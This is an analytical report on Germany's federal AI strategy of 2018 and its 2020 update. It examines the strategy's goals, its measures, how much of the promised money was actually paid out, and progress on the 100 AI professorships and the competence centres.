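# Germany's 2018 federal AI strategy and its 2020 update

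## What the government decided in 2018 and 2020, and why

Germany's federal strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), the *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz*, is a programme of research funding, business support, training and legal review. Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018. It is a policy paper without the force of law. The government said it would provide about €3 billion for the strategy up to 2025, and raised the sum to €5 billion in June 2020. It adopted an update (the *Fortschreibung*) on 2 December 2020.

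Merkel's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) governed in coalition with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD). Three ministries shared the lead on AI: research under Anja Karliczek (CDU), economic affairs under Peter Altmaier (CDU) and labour under Hubertus Heil (SPD). Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, run and largely fund the universities, so a good part of what the three ministers wanted was outside their powers.

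### How the strategy came about

Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues noted in the think-tank paper *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) that by that spring China, France and Japan had announced large AI programmes, while the German government was still drafting its own. In May the coalition's parliamentary leaders agreed to set up a study commission on AI in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. In their resolution, published by the CSU-Landesgruppe as *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), they called AI the greatest technological driver of digitalisation. In a federal government podcast, an interviewer asked Merkel whether Germany had missed its chance, since the big digital companies came from the United States and China. She answered that the country would have to make an effort, and singled out AI as the most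 dynamic development.

On 29 May 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel invited experts from universities, research institutes and companies to the Chancellery. The automation firm Beckhoff, whose managing director attended, lists research minister Anja Karliczek and the head of the Chancellery, Helge Braun, on the government's side. The experts' advice was not made public. Another guest's short web note, *At the Chancellor's national summit on artificial intelligence*, reports little more than that there was a dinner and that the discussion was off the record. The government later named the hearing as one of the starting points for its strategy, but an outsider cannot tell which measures came from it.

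The key points (*Eckpunkte*) followed on 18 July. The Bundesregierung (2018) promised in them to finish the strategy by the end of November and outlined many of its eventual measures. A critical article in the journal of FIfF (2018), an association of computer professionals, read the twelve-page paper as praise for the benefits of AI, above all for German business.

The ministries then asked nationwide associations, organisations, institutions and companies for written comments. According to de.digital, the government's portal for digital policy, they took account of 109 comments and of discussions in six expert forums. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) describes the respondents' disagreements in some detail. Some feared that stricter regulation would put off investors, while others wanted rules against opaque AI decisions. Civil society groups objected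 to public relations that merely sought acceptance, and asked for a real part in shaping the technology. The ministries still reported broad agreement with their goals, but this is their own summary of comments from organised interests and does not show what the wider public thought.

### The reasons the government gave

Two days before the cabinet met, Merkel told the news site t-online.de that Germany and Europe must lead in AI. "Our entire prosperity depends on this in no small way," she said, as translated in the German Federal Government's *AI - a brand for Germany*. She added that Europeans' ability to defend their values, the dignity of the individual and privacy in the digital era also depended on that lead.

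On the economic side, Altmaier said that digitalisation among medium-sized and exporting firms would add about 1.3 per cent of extra growth, more than any fundamental innovation since the steam engine. He gave no source or time span, and he was talking about digitalisation in general, so the figure is weak support for spending on AI in particular.

The key points contain a more careful economic argument. The federal government conceded that American and Asian companies dominated the business of linking user data, which also gave them an advantage in AI. But it argued that competition over data from factories, processes and products was only beginning, and that this market would eventually be much larger. Germany had a big manufacturing sector, a top position in logistics and a well-trained workforce, so on this reading it could still win in industrial AI even though it had lost the consumer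 internet. The government did not quantify this forecast, yet much depends on it, including the strategy's attention to the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, and to *Industrie 4.0*, the German term for digitally networked manufacturing.

Karliczek explained the values behind the strategy to the Bundestag in *Rede zur Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (Karliczek, 2019). She said Germany was not China and would never accept total control by the state, but it was not the United States either. It would go its own way with France and other democracies, and human dignity, personal rights and individual freedom would set limits on the technology. The argument is weak where it links leading in technology to setting the rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and the German Federal Government presented it as a first step towards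 shaping international rules. Europe took that step without leading in the consumer data business. The size of its market may give Europe some of the influence that Merkel expected from technological leadership.

### Three goals and a quality mark

The cabinet set three goals of equal rank. The first was to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, to help secure Germany's competitiveness. The second was to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly and for the common good. The third was to embed AI in society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms", through a broad public dialogue and active policy.

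In July the ministries had listed thirteen aims without headings. By November there were fourteen, grouped under the three goals. The equal ranking of the goals fits the make-up of the coalition. Heil, the labour minister, insisted that Germany invest at least as much in people as in technology. On the day of adoption, three SPD members of the Bundestag wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht* that they backed the aim of becoming a leading AI location, but that their group would not concentrate on business promotion alone. They also wanted further training, more humane working conditions and social inclusion (Schüle, Westphal and Tack, 2018).

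Giving its goals equal rank also let the government avoid choosing between them. For instance, it wanted far more usable data for AI and strict respect for people's control over their personal data. Where these goals conflicted, the government mostly promised to pursue both and to review the law.

The stated ambition varied slightly between documents. In the key points, the goal was for Germany to become *the* world's leading location for AI, but in the English text of the strategy it was to become "a leading centre". Three months later, Karliczek returned to the definite article in the Bundestag.

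The government labelled these plans "AI made in Germany", after "Made in Germany", the old mark of origin on industrial goods. It wanted the phrase to become a quality mark, recognised worldwide, for modern, secure applications that serve the common good and rest on European values. The label described a reputation the government hoped to earn, and no German authority would test products and award it. The government did promise work on technical standards, however, and said it would examine ways of auditing AI systems, both of which could have given the label some substance.

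### What counted as AI

The ministries acknowledged that AI has no generally valid definition and used the long-standing distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI. Strong AI means systems that match or exceed human intellectual capabilities. Weak AI means systems that solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science and that can optimise themselves. The German Federal Government focused the strategy on weak AI.

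Under that heading it placed five families of technique:

- systems that deduce statements by formal logic, including machine-based proofs that hardware or software is correct
- knowledge-based systems, which store human expertise and support experts
- pattern analysis and recognition, machine learning in particular
- robotics, meaning the autonomous control of robotic systems
- interaction between humans and machines through language, images and gestures

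The strategy's definition of AI covered firms that wanted help with classical expert systems as well as laboratories training neural networks. It excluded machines that match or surpass people across the full range of human abilities, and the strategy has no measures on them. In 2020 the government kept the definition and referred readers to it in a footnote.

### Twelve fields of action

The measures come in twelve fields. The table gives the most concrete commitment, or commitments, in each.

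| Field of action | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Research | A network of at least twelve centres and application hubs; at least 100 additional professorships; a Franco-German network; 50 flagship applications for the environment and climate |
| Innovation competitions | AI as a priority of a planned Agency for Breakthrough Innovations; a European cluster to fund joint projects over five years |
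| Transfer to business | AI trainers who contact at least 1,000 companies a year |
| Start-ups | Double the 2019 budget of EXIST, a programme for founders from universities |
| World of work | A German AI observatory; a "Centre for the Future" in each eastern Land |
| Training and skilled labour | Basic AI knowledge in vocational training, where appropriate |
| Public administration | Government data "open by default" |
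| Data | Faster access to Earth observation data, at 100 gigabits per second |
| Regulatory framework | A review of the law for gaps; easier text and data mining |
| Standards | A roadmap with DIN, the German standards institute |
| Networking | Work on common guidelines through the OECD, G7, G20 and United Nations |
| Dialogue with society | A Digital Work and Society Future Fund |

Most of the numbers are in the first five fields. The later commitments are weaker, with the government saying it "will assess", "will explore" or "is looking at the possibility" of taking action. The degree of commitment to the same plan can also vary between sections. In the summary, the government is pressing ahead with a trustworthy data infrastructure and a cloud platform for it, but in the chapter on data it would only "consider" setting them up.

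The centres were to include sites that concentrate on new methods and others that work on the problems of a particular industry, with "transfer hubs" attached to carry results into companies. The government "wanted" to create the professorships and had to explore ways of doing so with the Länder.

The AI trainers, at least 20 of them in 2019, would work from existing advice centres for the Mittelstand and visit firms to inform them about the technology. The target counted the companies contacted, regardless of whether they went on to use AI.

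The government planned a "virtual centre" with France. Existing institutes in the two countries would hold joint conferences, exchange staff and train doctoral students together. Both governments would also put out a joint yearly call for basic research in one subfield of AI.

The observatory was mainly a labour policy idea. It would track how AI spreads and affects work and society, and its findings would inform workplace guidelines. The government also promised to clarify in law that works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a say when an employer introduces AI or uses it to select job applicants. It also supported a French proposal for an international body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

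### The case for spreading the effort

The government had a limited budget but decided against concentrating it on one large institute or a few technologies. Its argument has two distinct parts.

AI research covers many different areas and moves in short cycles. The German Federal Government wrote that nobody can reliably predict how machine learning or neural networks will develop over a few years, or which technique will end up in which industry. A state that backs one method may therefore choose the wrong one, while a broad "ecosystem" lets researchers switch quickly when something new turns up. The key points also state that diversity in research is the precondition for later diversity on the market.

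Germany's AI expertise, users and applications are spread across the whole country. A single central cluster for all industries would not fit these long-established structures, and it could not serve every scientific, social and economic need. A machine builder in one region and a hospital in another want different things from AI, and both want help nearby. According to the ministries, most respondents to the consultation approved of this decentralised approach.

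Both parts are reasonable, but neither fully supports the conclusion. Uncertainty about methods is a reason to fund many of them, but one big institute could house many methods. The spread of industry is a good reason to have transfer hubs all over the country, but a weaker reason to scatter basic research, where a critical mass of people in one place may matter more. The government recognised the difficulty and wrote that the centres would need a high international profile, good infrastructure and competitive pay to attract the best people, because companies often paid much better. Its answer was to connect the sites in a national research consortium, so that together they might reach the critical mass each one lacked.

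### What changed in 2020

The 2018 strategy announced a revision for early 2020. The update came in December 2020, after a year in which the pandemic had disrupted most timetables. To prepare it, the government consulted experts in seven forums, on research, transfer, *Industrie 4.0*, mobility, health and care, the environment and climate, and the regulatory framework.

Two advisory commissions had also reported in the meantime. The government-appointed Data Ethics Commission made 75 recommendations on data and algorithmic systems in October 2019. The Bundestag's study commission on AI published its final report in October 2020, and the government wrote that it had taken up relevant ideas from that commission's work in every field of the update (Bundesregierung, 2020).

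The 2020 update replaced the twelve fields with five priorities: people (*Köpfe*, literally "heads"), research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. Much of the content carried over under the new headings. Across all five, the government put new emphasis on fighting the pandemic, the environment and climate, and European and international networks.

In the 2020 update, the government wanted to use AI in the pandemic to forecast outbreaks, model how an epidemic spreads, measure which interventions work and help develop vaccines. It planned new funding for AI in medical care and epidemiology, and "progress hubs" to bring data-supported medicine from university hospitals into ordinary care.

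The 2018 strategy mentioned AI's own energy demand but mostly treated AI as a tool for protecting the environment. The 2020 update devoted much more space to AI's environmental footprint. In it, the government promised a method for assessing AI's environmental effects, more research into how much carbon dioxide AI could save after accounting for rebound effects, and a "Sustainable AI" label.

The 2020 update also shifted the emphasis from a German brand to a European one. The 2018 strategy had used "AI made in Europe" in its chapter on regulation, as a name for the European approach to ethics. The update made it the umbrella name for a European research network that was meant to lead the world, with France, Canada and Japan as preferred partners. It kept "AI made in Germany" in a smaller role, as the name of a planned prize.

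The 2020 update gave computing power far more attention than the 2018 strategy had. The government now attributed the growing use of AI above all to the greater availability of large computing capacity, and said German researchers needed access to it. It planned to speed up the expansion of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three national supercomputing centres, to exascale (a billion billion calculations a second), and to build up a network of high-performance computers for universities. This fits a little awkwardly with the earlier case for spreading the effort, since machines of exascale size exist only in a few places. The update also put new emphasis on visible research structures and on "strengthening strengths". The government kept the decentralised model, but had evidently come to worry that its parts were too hard to see from abroad.

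The update repeats the 2018 figures of 100 professorships and a network of at least twelve centres and hubs. It omits the figures of 1,000 companies a year and 50 flagship applications, although the government continued and expanded the programmes behind them.

The reasons for the update were much the same. The research minister presented it to the Bundestag in April 2021 in *Rede zur Künstliche Intelligenz Strategie der Bundesregierung* (Karliczek, 2021), discussing microchips and quantum computers at some length before AI. She said it was still open which region of the world would set the technological standards and the values behind them. She argued that Germany had to aim for first place in these technologies because whoever comes second no longer earns any money.

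## How much money was promised, provided and spent

Most of the €3 billion announced in 2018 still had to come from future budgets. The government had set aside €500 million in the 2019 federal budget, for that year and the following ones. It expected to find the rest as Germany raised its spending on research and development towards 3.5 per cent of national output, a target that includes spending by companies as well as the state. It planned to use "a certain fraction" of that increase for AI but did not say how large. It also expected the federal money to attract enough from business, science and the Länder to at least double the total.

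Many of the figures on the strategy come from the government's answers to written questions from members of the Bundestag, which it is required to answer. Its reply to the Greens, then in opposition, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019), shows that only €50 million of the first year's €500 million was for spending in 2019. The other €450 million was commitment authority, which lets a ministry sign contracts that fall due in later years. In February 2019 the ministries could not yet use either amount because they had not agreed on an overall plan. The three lead ministries had about €92 million more for AI in their own 2019 budgets, so they could have paid out at most around €140 million that year.

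The Greens also asked how the €3 billion broke down by year and how much of it was for new measures. The government replied that it could settle this only in the coming budget rounds. It never fixed how much of the €3 billion would be additional funds, meaning money budgeted specifically for the strategy on top of what ministries already spent on AI. This makes the promise hard to check, because a ministry could relabel an existing robotics programme as AI without spending more than before.

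Research and development spending did not rise to 3.5 per cent of gross domestic product as expected. It was 3.08 per cent in 2021, 3.07 per cent in 2022 and, on preliminary data, 3.11 per cent in 2023, according to the government's figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *100 Fragen zur bildungs- und forschungspolitischen Bilanz* (2025). A flat share of a growing economy still means somewhat more money each year, but much less than if the share had risen to 3.5 per cent.

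### The extra €2 billion

The €2 billion that the coalition added in June 2020 came from its pandemic stimulus package. The federal government wanted to spend it mainly on supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, on opening up pools of data that nobody could yet use, and on long-term support for the six federally supported AI research centres, known as competence centres. It also wanted to link those centres with regional companies. In December 2020 the ministries were still planning how to divide the money.

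Under the 2020 update, a ministry that wanted more than these amounts for AI would have to offset the extra immediately, fully and permanently by giving up the same amount elsewhere. As worded, this applied only to sums above the €5 billion. But the part of the original €3 billion that the government had not yet budgeted still depended on later budgets. From December 2021, a different coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP, led by Olaf Scholz, drew up those budgets.

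### What the ministries had paid out by early 2024

The CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, asked how much of the €5 billion the government had paid out. The government replied in March 2024 that it had provided €3.5 billion in additional funds: €500 million through each of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets, and €2 billion from the stimulus package (Deutscher Bundestag, *Weiterentwicklung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, 2024). The ministries had paid out about €1.97 billion of this. They had legally promised a little over €1.04 billion more to projects but not yet paid it.

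| State of the €5 billion, early 2024 | € billion | Share of the €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Disbursed | 1.97 | 39% |
| Committed, not yet disbursed | 1.04 | 21% |
| Provided, not yet committed | 0.49 | 10% |
| Not provided | 1.50 | 30% |

The government had provided all of the stimulus money but only half of the original €3 billion. It listed no tranche from the 2022 budget or any later one. Although it had announced an increase of €2 billion, the total provided was only €500 million above the first promise, so the stimulus package in effect mostly replaced the missing tranches.

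With less than two years of the strategy's term left, the ministries had paid out €1.97 billion, which was 56 per cent of what the government had provided and 39 per cent of the €5 billion promised in 2020. Average spending for 2019 to 2023 was just under €400 million a year, slightly below the roughly €430 million a year that the 2018 plan would have meant if its €3 billion had been spread evenly over 2019 to 2025. The government was much further behind on its 2020 promise.

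The March 2024 count covers only additional funds. If the government always meant to take part of the €3 billion from ordinary research budgets, some of the missing €1.5 billion may have gone to AI without being counted. The government did not make this argument in its answer and gave no figures that would support it.

### After the term ended

The strategy ran until the end of 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a final account. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-backed network of experts from research, business and civil society, keeps a page of indicators on AI in Germany. In November 2026 the page still gave figures as of January 2024, listing €3.01 billion in additional money as "invested", of which €1.97 billion had been spent. The larger figure is the sum of the disbursed and committed amounts in the March 2024 answer, so about €1 billion of it had been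 committed but not yet spent.

The most recent estimate comes from an interested party, Bitkom, the main association of Germany's digital industry. Its 2025 paper *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* put spending by the end of 2025 at €3.5 billion, citing a 2024 OECD report. This was a forecast, and it equals everything the government had provided by March 2024. It is better read as an upper limit, because without new money, spending could reach that amount only if the ministries paid out every euro, including the €490 million or so that they had not yet committed by March 2024.

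Opposition parties kept asking for more detail but got little. In its March 2024 question, the CDU/CSU also asked how much was left for new AI projects in 2024 and 2025. The government referred to earlier answers for 2024 and said it could not give a figure for 2025 because the budget was unfinished. That summer the CDU/CSU asked for planned and actual AI spending in four ministries from 2023 to 2028. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Finanzierung digitaler Projekte* (2024), the government replied that AI money comes from many budget lines and that officials often cannot separate it from funding for other work. It listed only projects with a clear focus on AI in an online annex, and declined to release its detailed plans for the years after 2025.

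Die Linke, the left-wing party, tried again in 2025, asking how much money was available that year for promoting and using AI and how much had already been paid out. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (2025), the government again referred to an online annex. The question covered all federal AI money, including money for AI that the authorities use themselves, so even a complete answer would not show how much of the strategy's €5 billion had been spent. The government added that the strategy's overarching goals still stood and that it was pursuing them through the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, its current research and technology programme. When the Greens asked what share of that programme's money was for AI in science, the government gave no figure and repeated that it could not clearly separate such projects from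 others, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

The government has real difficulty totalling its AI spending, because AI is now used in medical research, weather models and tax administration, and any total depends on what is counted. But this does not explain why there is no final figure for the additional funds. The ministries budgeted that money specifically for the strategy, and in March 2024 they could state to the nearest €10 million how much of it they had paid out.

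### Too little, too slowly?

On 14 November 2018, before the cabinet had adopted the strategy, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, welcomed it but said that €3 billion up to 2025 amounted to €500 million a year, far too little for the importance that the government itself attached to AI (Bitkom 2018). A year later Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called the implementation disappointing. Bitkom (2019) said that the "modest" €500 million a year had so far had almost no effect, while Americans were discussing a programme of $100 billion.

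Bitkom's members develop and sell digital technology, so they stand to gain from the larger programmes that more money would fund. Bitkom also overstated the government's average annual funding, which is nearer €430 million over the seven budget years from 2019 to 2025. The first €500 million tranche included only €50 million to spend in 2019. Rohleder was therefore judging the effect of money that the ministries had mostly not been able to spend, which weakens his complaint about its effect but strengthens his complaint about speed.

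*Staatliche Investitionen in KI*, a Plattform Lernende Systeme chart from around the start of the strategy, compares Germany's €3 billion with pledges elsewhere. France had promised €1.5 billion over five years, or €300 million a year, which was less than Germany both in total and per year. For the United States, the chart gives a rough estimate of $11 billion and notes that the Pentagon alone spent about $7.4 billion in 2017 on AI and related fields such as big data. For China, it adds up $2 billion for AI and robotics, $1.68 billion for intelligent infrastructure and $2.1 billion for an AI park, with no firm end date. These figures mix annual spending with multi-year pledges, and civilian research with defence and construction. They still show that Germany's pledge was respectable by European standards and that a large part of the American lead was military.

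The government made a similar point in February 2019, when the Greens said that €500 million a year was too little. It replied that the €3 billion covered only the federal budget. It argued that comparisons with other countries should include spending by the Länder and take into account that most American federal money for AI is in the defence budget. The figure also left out the considerable sums that German companies spend, both inside and outside the IT industry. The government added that state spending could not replace the commitment of business.

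The reply is fair about the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether the sum was large enough for the goal. Costs have also risen. In December 2025 the government cited a European Commission estimate of €3 billion to €5 billion for building and running a single AI gigafactory, a very large computing centre for AI. Private operators are supposed to pay most of that, but one such site would cost about as much as Germany had planned to spend on its entire strategy. In May 2025 Bitkom called for at least €10 billion over five years, arguing that the old target dated from before the breakthrough of generative AI. It also wrote, again citing the OECD, that Germany trailed the United States and Britain in public AI funding per head.

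The best defence of the slow spending is that research projects run for several years and the state pays as the work proceeds. Most of the funded projects are of this kind, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. Nine-tenths of the first tranche was commitment authority, which suggests that the government planned for slow payment from the start. This explains well why ministries had not yet paid €1.04 billion of the money they had committed. It is a much weaker explanation for the €490 million they had not committed, and it does not explain the €1.5 billion that the government had not provided. A lack of applicants is not an obvious explanation either, at least among smaller companies. According to Bitkom, applications in past rounds of one programme that helps them carry out AI projects with universities and start-ups came to six to eight times the budget.

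Ministries also pay for AI out of their regular budgets. The research ministry planned to put more than €1.6 billion into AI in the parliamentary term that began in 2021 and ended early in 2025, according to a government answer to the CDU/CSU reported by Regensburger Nachrichten, a local news site. This suggests that the additional funds understate federal support for AI. However, the sum can't simply be added to the €3.5 billion, because it was a plan and the ministry may have counted some of the same additional funds in it.

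### The claim that the money would double

Nobody seems to have published a check of whether contributions from business, science and the Länder at least doubled the federal money. The government gave no method or baseline for its 2018 claim that they would, and did not say which contributions would count. It was also relying on partners who had promised nothing. In February 2019 it told the Greens that it had not coordinated the strategy with the Länder but would hold talks with them as it carried out the measures.

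In a loose sense the claim is almost certainly true. Venture capital firms and other investors put $4.2 billion into young German AI companies in 2025 alone, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, more than the federal government had provided for the strategy by March 2024. But the government had spoken of a leverage effect, meaning money that others spent because the federal government spent first. Investors worldwide put large sums into AI after 2022, and many of these companies would have found backers without any German strategy. Testing the claim would require adding up what companies and Länder contributed to the funded projects and estimating how much of it they would have spent anyway. The ministries should be able to add up the contributions fairly easily, since they approve the projects' budgets.

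## The 100 professorships and the research centres

In 2018 the government wanted to "create at least 100 additional professorships" in AI. The 2020 update reaffirmed the aim of supporting 100 new ones. "Support" is closer to what the federal government can do, because universities and the Länder set up professorships and choose their subjects. The posts belong to the Länder, and the federal government has no part in advertising or filling them, as it told the FDP in November 2020. It added that it was not funding the chairs themselves. It provides research prizes, start-up money for posts, and funding for long-term research structures and individual projects, and depends on universities to turn these into professorships.

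The 2018 strategy set no date or budget for the 100 professorships and did not allocate them among universities. The AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked about all three in spring 2019. The government replied only that it was preparing measures (Bundesregierung, *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren*, 2019). Six months after adopting the strategy, it had not decided how much of the 2019 money would go to professorships.

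### The routes to a chair

By November 2020 the research ministry was relying on four main routes to the 100 professorships. The figures below come from its answer to the FDP and from the federal government's answer to the AfD, *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*.

| Route | Federal budget in 2020 | Chairs filled by autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Humboldt Professorships for AI | €4.0 million | 2 |
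| AI competence centres | €23.7 million, for all their work | no figure |
| Tenure-track programme | €55.8 million, for all subjects | 15 |
| Excellence Strategy | no figure | no figure |

Only the first of these, the Humboldt Professorship for AI, was a new programme created for AI professors. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings researchers from abroad to Germany, already awarded Humboldt Professorships in every subject, and in 2019 it added professorships specifically for AI. Universities nominate researchers working abroad, who cannot apply themselves. Twice a year, an independent committee chooses among the nominees after peer review. Each professorship is worth up to €5 million. The government wanted 30 of them filled by the end of October 2024, which would cost €150 million at the full amount.

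The first two selection rounds drew 21 nominations. Seven of the nominees worked in Britain, four in the United States and three in Switzerland, and three of the 21 were women. By November 2020 two Humboldt professors for AI had been appointed. Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) wrote in *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for Bitkom, that one of these appointments, at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, was already settled under the ordinary Humboldt programme before the strategy came out, and that the foundation then moved it to the AI line. According to the government, the committee first chose the researcher in the regular line, while the AI line was still being set up, and formally confirmed the choice for the new line in autumn 2019. On either account, the professor would probably have come to Tübingen without the strategy.

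The tenure-track programme gives early-career researchers a post that can become a permanent professorship if they pass an evaluation. The federal government and the Länder launched it in 2016 to fund 1,000 posts until 2032. It is deliberately open to all subjects, and in 2020 the government ruled out adding posts for AI alone. The Excellence Strategy, a competition for outstanding university research, is also open to all subjects. The government could therefore count AI professors who came through these two programmes, but could not direct either programme towards AI.

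Universities of applied sciences, which focus on teaching and practical work, played at most a minor part in reaching the target of 100 professorships. The government told the FDP that its research programme for these universities would help build up AI expertise, but did not list it among the main measures for meeting the target.

### From 28 to 150

In November 2019 Bitkom said that about 30 professorships had been advertised. The government had advertised 30 Humboldt Professorships worldwide, according to its interim report that month. If Bitkom meant those, it was counting prizes open to nominations, and universities had not yet advertised 30 posts.

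Karliczek told the Bundestag's study commission on 8 September 2020 that 28 AI professorships had been filled. The federal government later explained that this figure covered chairs filled since November 2018 that resulted from research ministry funding or that the Länder had set up in connection with the federal measures. Fifteen of the 28 came from the tenure-track programme. The AfD, citing a media report, objected that the list included a chair in civil law and technology law at Berlin's Humboldt University.

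The government answered that it had funded AI for many years, that the strategy covered existing programmes as well as new ones, and that leaving out successful older programmes would distort the picture. That is reasonable for an overview of AI funding, but it is a poor way to test a promise of *additional* professorships. The 1,000 tenure-track posts were agreed two years before the strategy. The strategy may have encouraged universities to give some of them to AI, but this did not increase the total number of professors in the country. Without the 15 tenure-track posts, the count is 13, or 12 if the Tübingen chair was also included and is subtracted.

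The objection to the law chair is weaker, because Bitkom itself recommended placing some of the new chairs outside computer science, and the government agreed. But a broad definition of an AI chair makes it harder to say how many Germany already had. Huber and colleagues found at least 200 AI professors at German universities by going through the websites of computer science chairs. They left out lawyers and social scientists who study AI, as well as chairs where AI was only a secondary interest, so the ministry's 28 can't simply be added to their 200.

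In August 2023 Karliczek's successor, Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the FDP, presented an AI action plan for the research ministry. The opposition CDU/CSU parliamentary group wrote in *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023) that she had announced 150 additional AI professorships, and asked where they would be, when they would exist and which budget line would fund them. The plan's summary had listed them under *Neuerungen*, or innovations. But according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen*, the government replied to the CDU/CSU that universities had already gained 150 additional AI professorships in recent years with the ministry's support.

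Either the opposition mistook filled professorships for planned ones, which the heading made easy to do, or the news site reported planned professorships as filled. The first seems more likely, since the article credits the Bundestag as a source. In that case, the government had exceeded its target by half about two years before the strategy ended, and universities had filled more than 120 professorships in roughly three years, after filling 28 in the first two.

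Some acceleration is plausible because appointments take a long time. But the article gives no breakdown by programme or university, and if the ministry kept its 2020 counting rule, the 150 includes tenure-track posts that would have existed anyway. The figure therefore supports the claim that federal programmes helped to pay for well over 100 AI professors, but not that Germany has 100 more of them because of the strategy. No later federal count appears to have settled whether it does.

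The government lacked the baseline needed for a proper test. When the FDP asked how many AI professorships universities had advertised and filled in the five years before the strategy, the government replied that it had no information. It also had no exact statistics on how many people in Germany do AI research, because there was no agreed definition of AI.

The Länder own professorial posts and can create them directly. Bavaria planned 100 AI professorships of its own, and its science ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst, now puts the number newly created under its Hightech Agenda at 134. That is nearly as many as the federal government reported for the whole country. Some chairs may appear in both totals, because the federal count of 2020 included posts that the Länder had set up around federal measures.

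### Why the start was slow

Huber and colleagues expected the number of new professorships to cause problems. The federal and Bavarian plans together would roughly double the number of AI professors, then about 200. Germany had been gaining only about 640 professors a year across all subjects.

For the 70 chairs outside the Humboldt programme, the federal government first had to work out funding, equipment and subject with the Länder. Even when everything goes smoothly, at least a year usually passes between a university advertising a post and the new professor starting. Some searches fail because no suitable person applies, and others take years of negotiation.

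Candidates were scarce too. Jan Peters, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that 15 AI chairs were already vacant at the end of 2018. Large internet companies competed for the same people. Huber and colleagues cited starting salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 in the United States and said that companies could also offer better laboratories and often more freedom in research.

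Their most serious worry was that professors would move from one university to another. Someone who already holds an AI chair has the reputation and experience to win a new one, but leaves a vacancy behind, so the number of AI professors does not rise until the old university finds a successor. The FDP put this to the government, which answered that the Humboldt programme recruits from abroad and that government measures as a whole aim to raise the total. Recruiting from abroad is a good answer for 30 of the 100 chairs, but the government named no safeguard for the other 70.

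New professors also need money for staff, and much of it comes from competitive grants. In one AI competition run by the economics ministry, 16 of more than 130 consortia won funding. Huber and colleagues expected 100 more professors to make such competitions harder to win, because the budgets would not grow as fast. They concluded that more professorships would not automatically produce more research. Bitkom has an interest in some of their proposed remedies, such as part-time professors who also work in companies, but the paper's account of the appointment process doesn't depend on that interest.

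The government defended the pace in both of its November 2020 answers. It said that appointments had to be based on excellence, that the labour market was very competitive, and that the next generation of researchers also needed career paths. It had therefore designed the measures to run over several years, as budgets allowed, and it considered the interim result positive.

The point about the next generation is partly convincing. Professors usually stay in their posts for decades, so appointing 100 at once would have filled the field with whoever was available around 2019. But a plan over several years can still have dates. The FDP asked for a timetable for the 70 other chairs, and the government gave only the 2024 deadline for the Humboldt chairs.

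### Six centres and a network of twelve

The AI competence centres are the second of the four routes. Five are at universities: one each in Berlin, Munich and Tübingen, one shared by Dresden and Leipzig, and one shared by Dortmund and Bonn. The sixth is the DFKI, a research centre founded in the 1980s, whose sites include Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Osnabrück.

The university centres initially relied on temporary project funding. Appointing a permanent professor on that basis is a considerable risk for a university, so the government linked the new chairs at the centres to permanent funding. In June 2019 an international scientific board assessed the centres' expansion plans favourably and gave each centre its own recommendations, which a later evaluation was to take into account. The government then decided to double the project funding by 2022 and, together with the host Länder,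 to make it permanent.

Permanent funding was to begin on 1 January 2022 for each centre that passed a scientific review, according to the science news service idw. The federal government and the host Land each pay half. The federal share for the five university centres is up to €50 million a year, with a ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million for each centre, so the five can receive up to €100 million a year in total. By comparison, the 2020 federal budget for the competence centres was €23.7 million. The permanent funding is among the strategy's most durable results because it continues after the strategy ends. Its start date also helps to explain the slow start, because this route to a chair could hardly open fully before 2022.

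In February 2020 the government invited proposals for more application hubs in health care, but there seems to be no official list showing that the planned network of centres and hubs reached twelve. There are six centres, and whether hubs make up the other six depends on which funded projects count as hubs, a term the strategy never closely defined. In its action plan, the research ministry (BMBF, 2023) set a different kind of goal, to establish the centres as leading European institutions for AI research.

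### The example of Dresden and Leipzig

ScaDS.AI is a centre shared by Dresden University of Technology and Leipzig University, together with ten research institutes outside the two universities. The federal research ministry and the state of Saxony fund it jointly. For the new funding period, it planned up to twelve AI professorships, which it describes as a contribution to the national 100. It also planned one Humboldt chair according to idw, or two according to its own page, *AI Professorships*.

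The centre names six professors there, three in each city:

| Start | University | Subject of the chair |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Leipzig | Data privacy and security |
| April 2024 | Dresden | Scalable software architectures for data analytics |
| June 2024 | Dresden | Knowledge-aware AI |
| June 2024 | Dresden | Machine learning for spatial understanding |
| May 2025 | Leipzig | Multimodal machine learning |
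| April 2026 | Leipzig | Computer vision |

Five of these professors had started by the end of 2025, when the strategy's term ended, and a sixth started a few months later. That made six of a maximum of twelve, more than four years after permanent funding began. The page lists no Humboldt professor, although the universities may list one elsewhere.

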